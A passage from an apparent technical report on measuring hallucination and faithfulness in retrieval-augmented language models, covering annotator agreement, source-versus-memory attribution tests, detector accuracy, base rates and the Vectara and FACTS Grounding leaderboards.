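Rashkin and colleagues found something similar with nine trained annotators. Pairs of annotators agreed on attribution 88% to 92% of the time across four datasets. The annotators agreed with experts less often, 86% of the time for news summaries and 78% for answers to questions, mostly because they were more lenient when the wording was vague. The expert comparison covered only 50 examples per task.

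Agreement looks much worse on a rating scale. In the EmailSum study, people rated summaries from 1 to 5, and Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.09 and 0.23. Merging the ratings into bad, middling and good raised it to between 0.36 and 0.63. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.01 for faithfulness in one deployed retrieval system, which is close to chance. Yet the three annotators mostly agreed. Their average rating was 4.78 out of 5, and alpha can be near zero when ratings vary so little.

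More annotators won't necessarily settle the remaining disputes. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) found that disagreements about what follows from a text very often persist when researchers collect more ratings and vary the amount of context. The FaithBench annotators still disagreed about some summaries after discussing them. Labeling such claims "disputed" is more honest than labeling them by majority vote.

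### Judging a whole summary or each sentence

Under most definitions, one unsupported sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful. If each sentence is scored 1 for supported or 0 for unsupported, the answer's score is the lowest of these. Zhang, Feng and Zhou suspected in *Averaging Bias* (August 2026) that people don't judge this way. Someone who reads a three-sentence summary with one error may form a good overall impression and pass it, as if using the average score of 0.67.

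The benchmarks they studied have one label per summary and none for single sentences, so they had five open-weight language models judge each sentence. They then tested whether the benchmark's labels correlated better with the minimum or the average of those judgements. A judge's mistakes could distort this comparison, because wrongly flagging one sentence drops the minimum to zero but lowers the average only slightly. To rule this out, an annotator checked 492 sentences by hand, and every model's error rate was low enough for the comparison to hold.

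The correlations below are for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five models. The last two columns cover summaries that the benchmark labels faithful but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence. An annotator reviewed up to 25 of these per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with average | Faithful summaries flagged by all five | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
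|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The average did better for all five models on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on the other two datasets. Many of the gaps are small. Zhang, Feng and Zhou argue that even a large bias can produce a small gap. In their simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the gap was 0.03 even when 60% of the labels followed the lenient rule.

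HaluEval gives the most statistically certain result, but it may be weak evidence about human judgment, since Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as its annotator. The manual review is more convincing. It confirmed that 61 of 78 flagged sentences were real errors, all in summaries that had been labeled faithful. The sample is small, but it shows that a summary labeled faithful can still contain unsupported sentences.

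These choices can change a reported hallucination rate enormously. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, about five sentences each. For GPT-5, 6% of sentences were contradicted or fabricated. Another 16% were Out-Dependent or ambiguous, even though the prompt told the model to use only the passage. If *p* is the share of bad sentences and a summary has five, the chance that it contains at least one is

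1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

provided that errors are independent. Ding and colleagues found that an error in one sentence says little about the next, so this is a reasonable approximation, though the true figure will be lower if errors cluster in difficult documents. The last column of the next table uses the lenient rule from the simulation, under which a summary passes if at least half of its sentences do.

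| What counts as a bad sentence | Sentences | Summaries with at least one | Summaries that fail the lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted or fabricated | 6% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Also Out-Dependent or ambiguous | 22% | 71% | 7% |

So the same model output could produce a hallucination rate anywhere from 0.2% to 71%. Real annotators fall somewhere between the strict and lenient rules, and a benchmark with one label per summary doesn't show where. Anyone who publishes a rate should say whether it counts claims, sentences or whole answers, which inferences the judges accepted, and how often the judges agreed with each other. Without that information, readers can't rule out that a difference of a few points between two products comes entirely from the judging.

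## Whether a statement came from the source or from memory

Comparing an answer with the emails shows whether they support it, but not where the model got it. Suppose the search had also returned Northwind's contract, which sets payment at 30 days. The contract would then support the claim "Payment is due in 30 days", whether the model took the number from the contract or produced it from memory because 30 days is a common payment term.

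Whether a model read a statement in the source or recalled it from memory matters when the source changes. Suppose this year's contract says 30 days and next year's says 45. A model that reads the term will write "45 days" next year, while one that relies on memory may still write "30 days". A support check on this year's answer would not reveal the problem, because "30 days" matches the current contract either way.

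### Support and origin

Support and origin can be combined in four ways. The origins in this table are assumptions, since nobody can read them off the answer.

| | Taken from the retrieved text | Taken from memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | The price, copied from Dana's email | "30 days", written from habit with the contract in the prompt |
| **Not supported** | "Legal has approved the contract", a distortion of the email about clause 7 | Northwind's office in Leeds |

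*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as *correct* if the cited document supports the statement. The citation is *faithful* only if the document was also retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. This is narrower than the usual meaning of "faithful", which requires only agreement with the source.

A model might answer that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cite a document that says so. If the model produced the answer from memory and then found a document to match, the citation is called *post-rationalised*. The output would be identical if the answer had come from the document, so researchers have to find out what the model would have written if the document had been different.

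### Changing the record

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test whether a statement came from the retrieved passages or from the model's memory by editing the passages. They find a value, such as a year, that appears in both the passages and the model's answer. They replace it everywhere in the passages with a false value and ask the question again. If the model gives the new value, it used the passages, and if it repeats the old value, it used its memory.

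The test covered six models and 800 factual questions. Among five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share of claims from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 15.7%. These figures depend heavily on how the passages were edited. With Qwen2.5 7B, moving a date by 2 to 5 years gave 4.6%, while moving it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%, perhaps because the passage then looked wrong. Leaving the original value in the passage titles roughly doubled the measured rates.

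In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model reported both the edited value and the one from memory, and flagged the source as apparently mistaken. The test wasn't designed for this kind of answer, which is probably what a reader would want.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, remove the deciding information instead of replacing it. Each of their 3,344 test items has one question and two nearly identical contexts. In one item, the full context dates the start of compulsory schooling in Massachusetts to 1852, and the other version omits the state and the year. The prompt tells the model to use only the context. A model passes an item if it answers correctly with the full context and declines with the reduced one:

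pairwise accuracy = P( *y*⁺ is correct and *y*⁻ is "I don't know" )

where *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ are its two responses. This makes faithfulness a property of how a model responds to a change, which no single answer can show.

Of the 39 models and settings tested, 35 were clearly more likely to answer without evidence than to decline when they had it. The best, Qwen3.5 9B with written reasoning, passed 64.4% of items on average. But reasoning raised the rate at which Qwen3.6 27B answered without evidence from 27.9% to 56.6%.

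Zhang and colleagues count a correct answer given with the reduced context as a leak from memory. Average leakage ranged from 5.8% to 14.7% across model families. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses. The measure also misses some use of memory, because a quarter of the average comes from items whose expected answer is fictional, where a remembered fact counts as wrong.

Passing a pair doesn't prove that the model read the answer in the context, because it may have already known the answer and noticed when the evidence was missing. The fictional items are more revealing because their contexts contradict what the model is likely to remember. Every model did worse on these than on the true versions of the same questions. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 86.4% correct to 34.5%. It declined to answer only 13.8% of the fictional versions, so it got about half of them wrong, but the results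 don't show how many of those wrong answers repeated the remembered fact.

A model has no memory of a private contract, so an email assistant should face conflicts between source and memory less often. But a habit of writing "30 days" could have the same effect.

### When the retrieved text cannot settle the question

It is easier to tell where a statement came from when the retrieved text doesn't contain enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. A judge can decide this before the model writes anything. The two Northwind emails are sufficient for "What price did Dana offer?" but not for "When is payment due?"

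Under this strict definition, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

On three standard question sets, leading 2024 models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues think memory explains most of these correct answers, but not all. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess could be right, and sometimes the context supplied a missing piece that the model could combine with memorized information.

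They also labelled a harder set by hand. The table counts the responses to the 52 questions in it with insufficient context.

| Model | Declined | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32 | 12 | 8 | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38 | 4 | 10 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29 | 5 | 18 | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 | 5 | 19 | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26 | 5 | 21 | 81% |

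These models are old and 52 questions is a small sample, but most of the models were wrong far more often than right when they answered these questions without enough evidence. Questions about private email are probably more like these than like the standard questions. Retrieval can also make a model less likely to decline to answer. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them.

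### Comparing probabilities with and without the source

Editing the records and asking again is practical in a test, but not for every live answer. A cheaper approach is to calculate how probable a phrase is without the source and compare that with its probability when the source is present. Cao and colleagues did this for names, dates and numbers in news summaries. If *e* is the phrase, *c* is the rest of the summary and *S* is the source, the two probabilities are:

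P(*e* | *c*) = ∏ₜ P( *e*ₜ | *e*₁ … *e*ₜ₋₁, *c* )

P(*e* | *c*, *S*) = ∏ₜ P( *e*ₜ | *e*₁ … *e*ₜ₋₁, *c*, *S* )

Here *e*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the phrase. A large rise from P(*e* | *c*) to P(*e* | *c*, *S*) suggests that the source provided evidence for the phrase. The numbers below are invented for a case where the retrieved text includes the contract and an email signature with Northwind's address.

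| Phrase | In the retrieved text? | P(*e* \| *c*) | P(*e* \| *c*, *S*) | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "$48,000" | Yes | 0.001 | 0.90 | 6.80 |
| "30 days" | Yes | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| "Leeds" | Yes | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| "Monday" | No | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The comparison works well for the price, which the model couldn't have predicted without the source. It fails for "Leeds", which the source supports but which scores lower than the invented call on Monday. The model already gave "Leeds" a very high probability without the source, so the source could raise it only slightly.

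Cao and colleagues gave a simple classifier both probabilities, along with whether the phrase appeared in the article. The classifier judged whether a phrase was true with 91.0% accuracy. It judged whether the article supported the phrase with 93.1% accuracy, but checking only whether the phrase appeared in the article gave 92.9%, so the probabilities added almost nothing to that judgment. True additions, like supported phrases, tended to be highly probable given the article. For example, the article about Mr Juncker makes his title likely without stating it.

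Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, applies the comparison to each sentence of an answer based on several passages. For a sentence of *n* tokens *y*₁ … *y*ₙ, the score is the average gap:

gap = (1/*n*) Σₜ [ log p( *y*ₜ | *y*₍<ₜ₎, *S* ) − log p( *y*ₜ | *y*₍<ₜ₎ ) ]

where *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the text of the answer before token *t*. A scoring model reads the finished answer once with the retrieved text and once without it, and the detector flags sentences with a small gap. The method can also remove one chunk of the text at a time. The chunk whose removal lowers a sentence's probability most is its likely source. Three annotators found that this chunk fully or partly supported 82.5% of 120 supported sentences.

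Bouke measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported sentence is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the RAGTruth data, the gap had an AUC between 0.717 and 0.745 with six scoring models. A language model prompted as a judge reached 0.853 but used about 47 times as much computing as the smallest scoring model. On a set of mostly short factual answers, the gap had an AUC of only 0.603.

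The method has several known weaknesses:

- If the scoring model could have written a supported sentence from memory, the gap is small and the detector flags it wrongly.
- If an invented sentence fits the topic of the emails, removing them makes it less probable, so it can escape.
- If several chunks contain the same evidence, removing any one of them changes little. Email replies often quote earlier messages, so Dana's offer might appear three times.

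None of the scoring models had written the answers. The gap therefore measures how much the text helped the scorer predict a sentence, which may differ from how much the writing model relied on the text.

Abbas and colleagues tested ten methods on claims whose origin they had established by editing the passages. Comparing probabilities at the disputed word worked best, with an average AUC of 0.79. Averaging over the sentence scored about 0.7, and methods that remove passages scored 0.59 to 0.67.

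Even 0.79 is too low to act on when few claims come from memory. Suppose 8% do, and a detector catches 70% of them while wrongly flagging 25% of the rest. Only about one in five flagged claims would actually come from memory. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the comparison measures whether the model had memorized a fact, not whether it answered from memory. For example, a model may have memorized an address but still copy it from the email.

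*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this ambiguity in its data by constructing examples in which the model has only the context or only its stored knowledge available, though a live assistant usually has both.

### Citations added after the fact

Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents to cite. These citations can be correct, but they don't show how the model reached the answer. Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model that writes its own citations can also cite documents it didn't use to produce the answer.

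In one experiment, researchers had Cohere's Command R+ answer questions with citations, then took a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document. The phrase alone supports nothing, so the model shouldn't cite that document for it. When the researchers asked again and the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, 57% when it was relevant but hadn't been cited before, and 55% when it had been cited for something else.

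The paper's abstract describes this result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the figure applies to phrases planted in one kind of document, not to ordinary citations. The test also doesn't show that the answers came from memory. The document with the real evidence was normally still in the prompt, so the model may have read the answer there and cited a different document because the words matched.

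van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found signs of such matching inside Llama 3.1 8B, whose decisions to cite rely heavily on shallow cues such as a mention of the same entity.

Abbas and colleagues provide more direct evidence about memory. The four models they tested with more than 1.5 billion parameters attached citations to between 89% and 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages. Automatic support checkers couldn't distinguish the two groups, even though the passages had been edited to give different values from the ones the models remembered. This is partly a flaw in those checkers, because a careful reader would notice the wrong year. With the original passages, even a perfect support check would find no error, because the remembered values would match the text.

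### Correct answers from unsupported reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can go beyond the source even when the answer doesn't. Suppose a model writes that Northwind bills $12,000 a quarter, which is $4,000 a month. The monthly figure is right and follows from Dana's email, but no email mentions quarterly bills. If the employee then asks when the first bill will arrive, the model could give a wrong answer based on the invented quarterly schedule.

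In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in small reasoning models answering questions about news articles. They used a larger model to judge the answers and each sentence of the reasoning.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer supported | 67.4% | 92.0% |
| Every reasoning step supported | 6.0% | 28.4% |
| Every key step supported | 39.1% | 52.9% |

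The 6% figure exaggerates the problem, because one stray sentence can fail a long chain of reasoning. The row for key steps, which includes only the steps most relevant to the answer, is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is still large.

Nie and colleagues then took cases where the answer was correct but the reasoning was unsupported, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the bad steps. The models gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% and 48.8% of these questions. For each case, the researchers kept whichever of five questions caused the most errors, so ordinary follow-up questions would probably cause fewer. The results also come from very small models and may not apply to large ones.

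When a model is asked where its answer came from, its reply is hard to interpret. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied such replies in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When they removed or replaced the document in a model's stored internal state after it had answered, its reply about the source never changed. When they copied in the state that another run had produced while processing the same question and answer, the reply always followed that other run.

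So the reply depends on a trace left over from answering, not on rereading the document. But Afendulev and colleagues couldn't tell whether this trace reflects the model's use of the document or only the fact that the document contained the answer. They don't claim that the replies are reliable in general.

### Whether origin belongs in the definition

The definition of a hallucination should not depend on whether a statement came from the source or from memory. An employee can open the retrieved records to check whether they support a statement, but the records don't show where the model got it, and the best methods for estimating that are often wrong. A definition that required statements to come from the source would also count "payment is due in 30 days" as a hallucination when the contract says so, just because the model would have written it without the contract.

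The best argument for including origin is that support can be hard to judge. Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where documents are complex and a reader may trust a citation without being able to verify it fully. Knowing that the model used the document would then be useful. But this is a reason to measure origin as well, as *ProvenAI* (2026) does by separately scoring the correctness of the answer, the choice of citations and the influence of each document.

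A developer can test whether a statement came from the source or from memory by changing 30 days to 45 in a contract in a test mailbox, asking the question again and checking whether the answer changes. The results of Abbas and colleagues suggest using plausible values and changing every copy, including those in email subject lines and quoted replies. If the model still writes "30 days", its answer contradicts the contract, which is already a hallucination under the ordinary definition.

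## Measuring how often answers go beyond their source

Changing one contract shows how an assistant handles one document. To find out how often its answers contain unsupported claims, a developer has to score many answers in the same way. The usual method has three steps:

1. Split the answer into stand-alone claims.
2. Compare each claim *c* with the permitted source *S*. Set *s*(*c*) = 1 if *S* supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't.
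3. Divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims.

The result is the answer's *faithfulness score*, the same share that RAGChecker reports. For an answer *y* with claims *C*(*y*):

faithfulness(*y*) = Σ *s*(*c*) / |*C*(*y*)|

The Northwind answer scores 3/7, or 0.43.

The score depends partly on how the program splits the answer into claims. It might split Dana's offer into two claims, one for the term and one for the price. The answer would then have eight claims, four of them supported, and its score would rise to 0.50 even though the answer hadn't changed. An answer with no claims, such as "I can't help with that", has no score because the formula divides by zero. The developer has to decide whether to count it as perfect or leave it out.

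An evaluator must also choose whether to average the scores of several answers or pool their claims. Suppose a second answer makes one claim, and the emails support it. The average of the two scores is (3/7 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.71, but only four of the eight claims are supported, so the pooled score is 0.50. The average treats every answer equally, so it hides problems concentrated in long answers.

### A high score without any documents

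Some tools report a "faithfulness" score that doesn't measure whether the sources support the answer. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of retrieving passages from medical research to answer 250 questions. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and judged them, using an evaluation tool called DeepEval. Average faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieved passages, but rose to 0.978 when the model was given none.

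The tool took off points only for claims that contradicted the passages, so an answer given without passages lost none. But earlier, the paper describes the metric as measuring whether the passages support every claim. By that standard, an answer given without passages should score zero.

The two rules give very different results for the Northwind answer:

| What the score counts | With the two emails | With no emails |
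|---|---|---|
| Claims that the source supports | 3/7 = 0.43 | 0/7 = 0 |
| Claims that the source doesn't contradict | 6/7 = 0.86 | 7/7 = 1 |

Under the second rule, a developer could get a perfect score by deleting the emails.

Bal and Puhan call the 0.978 a measurement artefact and warn against interpreting faithfulness scores on their own. The answers without passages scored only 0.287 for relevance to the question, compared with 0.658 to 0.701 for the others. But Bal and Puhan also take the high faithfulness scores with passages as evidence that telling the model to use only the documents suppressed hallucination. The metric can't show that, because a model could add any number of unsourced claims without lowering its score.

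A developer can check for this problem by giving the tool an ordinary answer and an empty source. If the score is high, the tool isn't measuring support.

### Rates per claim, per answer and per hundred words

A hallucination rate can also be the share of claims that are unsupported, the share of answers that contain an unsupported claim, or the number of unsupported claims per hundred words. If the Northwind answer is 80 words long, its four unsupported claims give rates of 57%, 100% and 5 per hundred words.

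The choice can change which model looks better. The table uses Niu and colleagues' counts for the 2,965 responses each model wrote, except in the last column, which covers only the venue descriptions.

| Model | Responses with a hallucination | Hallucinated spans | Spans per hundred words (venues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 401 | 533 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 406 | 485 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,677 | 3,799 | 1.53 |
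| Mistral 7B | 1,953 | 3,562 | 1.51 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 produced almost the same number of responses containing hallucinations, but GPT-4 produced fewer hallucinated spans. Mistral 7B produced more responses with hallucinations than Llama 2 13B but fewer hallucinated spans, so it averaged fewer spans per affected response.

For venue descriptions, GPT-4 had slightly fewer hallucinated spans than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its rate per hundred words was 50% higher. Its descriptions must therefore have been much shorter, at roughly 130 words against 210. A rate per hundred words favours a model that pads its answers with text free of hallucinations. A rate per answer favours shorter answers, since Niu and colleagues found that longer responses tended to contain more hallucinations.

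The percentage of answers with at least one unsupported claim is the most useful measure for an email assistant, because an employee reads and acts on a whole answer. The percentage of claims that are unsupported is a good addition, since it distinguishes an assistant that makes one unsupported claim per answer from one that makes four.

### What detectors take in and what they return

Reading every answer by hand is slow, so developers use detectors for the second step, and sometimes for the whole procedure.

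| Detector | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | A passage and a claim or sentence | A score for how well the passage supports it | Claims that depend on two passages |
| Trained span detector | The source and the whole answer | The unsupported stretches of text | Subtle changes of meaning |
| Language model as judge | Instructions, the source, and the answer or a list of its claims | A verdict, sometimes with reasons | Flagging too much, or applying a different rule from the one intended |
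| Consistency check | Several answers to the same question | How well they agree | Inventions that the model repeats |
| Activation monitor | The model's internal state as it answers, and the source | A distance between the two | Answers on the right topic with incomplete evidence |

**Entailment models** decide whether one text follows from another. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes their development. An early one, SummaC, compared a summary with its document sentence by sentence. AlignScore later compared larger chunks, and MiniCheck was trained on faulty examples that GPT-4 had generated. Comparing one sentence at a time is risky for email, because a deadline like Dana's depends on both the wording and the date at the top.

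Companies also sell detectors. Vectara offers one called HHEM, which gives a summary a score from 0 to 1, and the company counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. This single score doesn't show whether the source contradicts a claim or just doesn't mention it.

**Span detectors** mark the exact words that lack support, so they are more useful to someone correcting an answer, but they are harder to build. Niu and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 13B to copy out the hallucinated parts of a response, and the model found evident errors more reliably than subtle ones.

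**A language model acting as a judge** needs no special training, and a developer can write the intended rule into its prompt. But models don't always follow such a rule, as the ClosureBench results showed.

**Consistency checks** compare a model's answers with each other rather than with the source. SelfCheckGPT, for example, asks the model for several more answers and looks for disagreements, on the theory that invented details vary from one answer to the next. An invented call on Monday might become a call on Tuesday. But the check would miss an unsupported "30 days" if the model wrote it every time.

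### How accurate detectors are

The F1 score combines *precision*, the share of a detector's flags that are right, with *recall*, the share of bad answers that it flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Niu and colleagues tested how well several detectors could identify which responses to 450 of the RAGTruth inputs contained any hallucination.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
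|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | 37.1% | 92.3% | 52.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT, using GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49.7% | 71.9% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 46.9% | 97.9% | 63.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 76.9% | 80.7% | 78.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo caught nearly every bad response, but more than half of its flags were wrong. That share was two thirds on question answering, the task closest to an email assistant's.

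When hallucinations are common, a detector can get a respectable F1 by flagging almost every response. On the full RAGTruth collection, a program that flagged every response would have a precision of 43.1%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 60%. The test portion seems to contain fewer hallucinations, so the program's F1 would be lower there.

The much smaller Llama model did better, probably in part because it was trained on thousands of other responses labelled under the same guidelines. That training could have taught it the annotators' conventions, such as treating a null as unknown. Both models had more trouble finding the exact hallucinated text, with an F1 of 52.7% for Llama and 28.3% for GPT-4 Turbo.

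*Balanced accuracy* avoids the problem with F1 by averaging the share of bad answers flagged and the share of good answers passed. A detector that flags every answer scores 50%, as does one that guesses by coin flip. On the deliberately difficult summaries in FaithBench, the best detectors originally scored close to 50%.

Tamber and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer detectors. They tested only summaries that annotators had labelled unwanted or consistent, leaving out those labelled benign or questionable. The best detector, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 68.8%. Some of the difficulty comes from the choice of passages. With one prompt, GPT-4o scored 62.5% on FaithBench but 85.1% on RAGTruth's news summaries.

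Their results also suggest that splitting a summary into claims, the first step of the usual procedure, may not help every detector. It helped some of the small ones, and one version of HHEM went from 52.6% to 66.7% on FaithBench. But across four datasets, GPT-4o averaged 73.0% when given a list of claims and up to 77.4% when given the whole summary. The prompts also differed, so splitting may not be the whole reason for the gap, but a developer shouldn't assume that it improves a strong judge.

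Tamber and colleagues then introduced FaithJudge. To judge a summary, FaithJudge prompts a model with other summaries of the same article and the errors that people marked in them. For FaithBench, it used nine annotated examples per summary. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%.

The 84.0% comes from the first and last rows of this table, which shows what FaithJudge did with each kind of summary:

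| Annotators' label | Flagged | Passed | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted hallucination | 322 | 74 | 81% |
| Questionable | 38 | 29 | 57% |
| Benign hallucination | 34 | 50 | 40% |
| Consistent | 27 | 176 | 13% |

A detector that applies the strict rule should flag every summary in the benign row, and a tolerant one should flag none. FaithJudge flagged 40%, which fits neither rule.

FaithJudge also needs human annotations of other answers based on the same document. That is feasible for comparing models on a fixed set of test documents, but nobody will have annotated nine answers about Dana's email before an employee asks about it. The benefit was also smaller for question answering, where FaithJudge scored 85.4% on a selection of RAGTruth's data, compared with 81.6% for an ordinary prompt.

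Some newer work aims for speed. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, check an answer by reading the internal activations of the model that writes it. These are the lists of numbers that the model computes while processing text. The method averages the activations for the most important words in the answer to get one vector, *a*, and converts the retrieved text into another vector, *d*. It then measures the distance between them:

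*D* = √[ (*a* − *d*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − *d*) ]

The matrix Σ describes how these differences normally vary. Its inverse gives more weight to departures in directions where supported answers rarely vary. The detector flags an answer if *D* exceeds a threshold that the researchers set using 200 labelled examples.

On medical questions answered by Llama 3 8B, the method had an AUC of 0.942, close to the 0.948 of GPT-4o as a judge. The method took less than a millisecond per answer, while GPT-4o took about five seconds. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, so a current judge might have a larger lead.

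Yu and colleagues created the errors in the main test by replacing the retrieved text with text that contradicted the answer, which makes them easier to detect than most natural errors. In a harder test, they left only part of the evidence in place. On questions that require several Wikipedia passages, the AUC for Llama 3 was 0.993 for separating supported answers from contradicted ones, but 0.855 for separating supported answers from partly supported ones. The payment term in the Northwind answer resembles the errors in the harder test, because the emails are about the right contract but don't contain the term. The method also needs access to the model's activations, which a company usually doesn't have when the model runs on a supplier's servers.

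### Why most flags can be wrong

As with claims from memory, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms when bad answers are rare. Suppose 5% of an assistant's answers contain an unsupported claim. A detector flags 90% of those answers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
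| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

This detector has a balanced accuracy of 90%, higher than FaithJudge achieved on FaithBench, but only 45 of its 140 flags (32%) are correct. If 40% of the answers were bad, 86% of its flags would be correct. Precision measured on a test set with many bad answers therefore overstates the detector's precision on an assistant that rarely gives them.

A pass is much more informative. Only 5 of the 860 passed answers are bad, about 0.6%, compared with 5% of answers overall.

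The same numbers show why a developer shouldn't report the share of flagged answers as the hallucination rate. The detector flags 14% of answers when only 5% are bad. If the developer knows how often the detector makes each kind of mistake, a simple formula corrects the figure:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of bad answers caught − false alarm rate)

Here the estimated true rate is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, or 5%. This estimate is sensitive to errors in its inputs. If the false alarm rate were 8% instead of 10%, the same 14% would imply a true rate of about 7%. The developer therefore needs people to label a reasonably large sample of the assistant's own answers, including many that the detector passed.

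### What the public leaderboards count

Two well-known leaderboards compare how closely models keep to documents. They apply different rules, and their scores run in opposite directions.

Vectara asks models to summarise articles and reports the share of summaries that its detector scores below 0.5. A new version in late 2025 expanded the test from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens and about half of them technically complex. The prompt restricts the model to the passage and forbids inference. This is stricter than the ordinary test of support, because it would rule out Northwind's monthly cost even though the figure follows from the emails. Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports how often each model answered.

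FACTS Grounding, from Google, covers question answering and rewriting as well as summaries. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, language models first check whether a response properly addresses the request, then whether the document fully supports the response. The original version used three judges from different companies to reduce the risk of a judge favouring its own model family. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the benchmark, it emphasised that answers should be detailed enough to satisfy the user as well as accurate, so a model can't succeed by saying very little.

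| | Vectara | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Main figure | Share of summaries with a hallucination | Share of responses that pass |
| Better result | Lower | Higher |
| Unit | A whole summary | A whole response |
| Judge | Vectara's own detector | Language models |
| Refusals | Left out of the rate | Likely to fail the first step |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% hallucinated | 69.0% passed |
| GPT-5 | More than 10% hallucinated | 69.6% passed |

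The FACTS results for these two models are from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro failed 31% of the time, but not all of those failures were necessarily hallucinations. Some responses may have been well supported but missed part of the request. The two leaderboards use different documents, tasks and judges, so subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't show how many responses failed this way.

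When the new Vectara leaderboard launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%, well below larger models known for their reasoning. Since the detector flagged only 3.3% of that model's summaries, false alarms on them must be fairly rare. But a model can get a low rate without writing good summaries. Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, acknowledge that a model could avoid hallucinations by copying parts of the article.

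They also compared how the older version of the leaderboard and human annotators ranked the ten models in FaithBench. When all kinds of hallucination counted, the leaderboard put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order from the annotators, while FaithJudge reversed only six. The new leaderboard uses a different, commercial version of the detector and new articles, so it may agree better with the annotators.

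FACTS Grounding has changed too. In the first published results, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, with 83.6%. Google DeepMind (2025) later released a second version as part of a group of four benchmarks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best Grounding score among the leading models, with 74.2%. The test was different, so the lower score doesn't show that models had become worse. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Models released since then may well do better on both leaderboards.

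The overall "FACTS Score" is easy to confuse with the Grounding score. It is the average of all four benchmarks. For Gemini 3 Pro, that is

(69.0 + 46.1 + 76.4 + 83.8) / 4 ≈ 68.8

The other three scores cover questions about images, questions answered from memory and questions answered with web search. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about five points higher on keeping to a document. A company choosing a model for its email assistant should compare the Grounding scores.

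### Tests with known answers

Researchers can avoid using detectors by building a test whose correct answers are known in advance. In *HalluWorld*, Liu and colleagues did this with small simulated maps containing rooms, doors, objects and hazards such as fire. A program tracks everything on the map, so it can mark a model's answers automatically.

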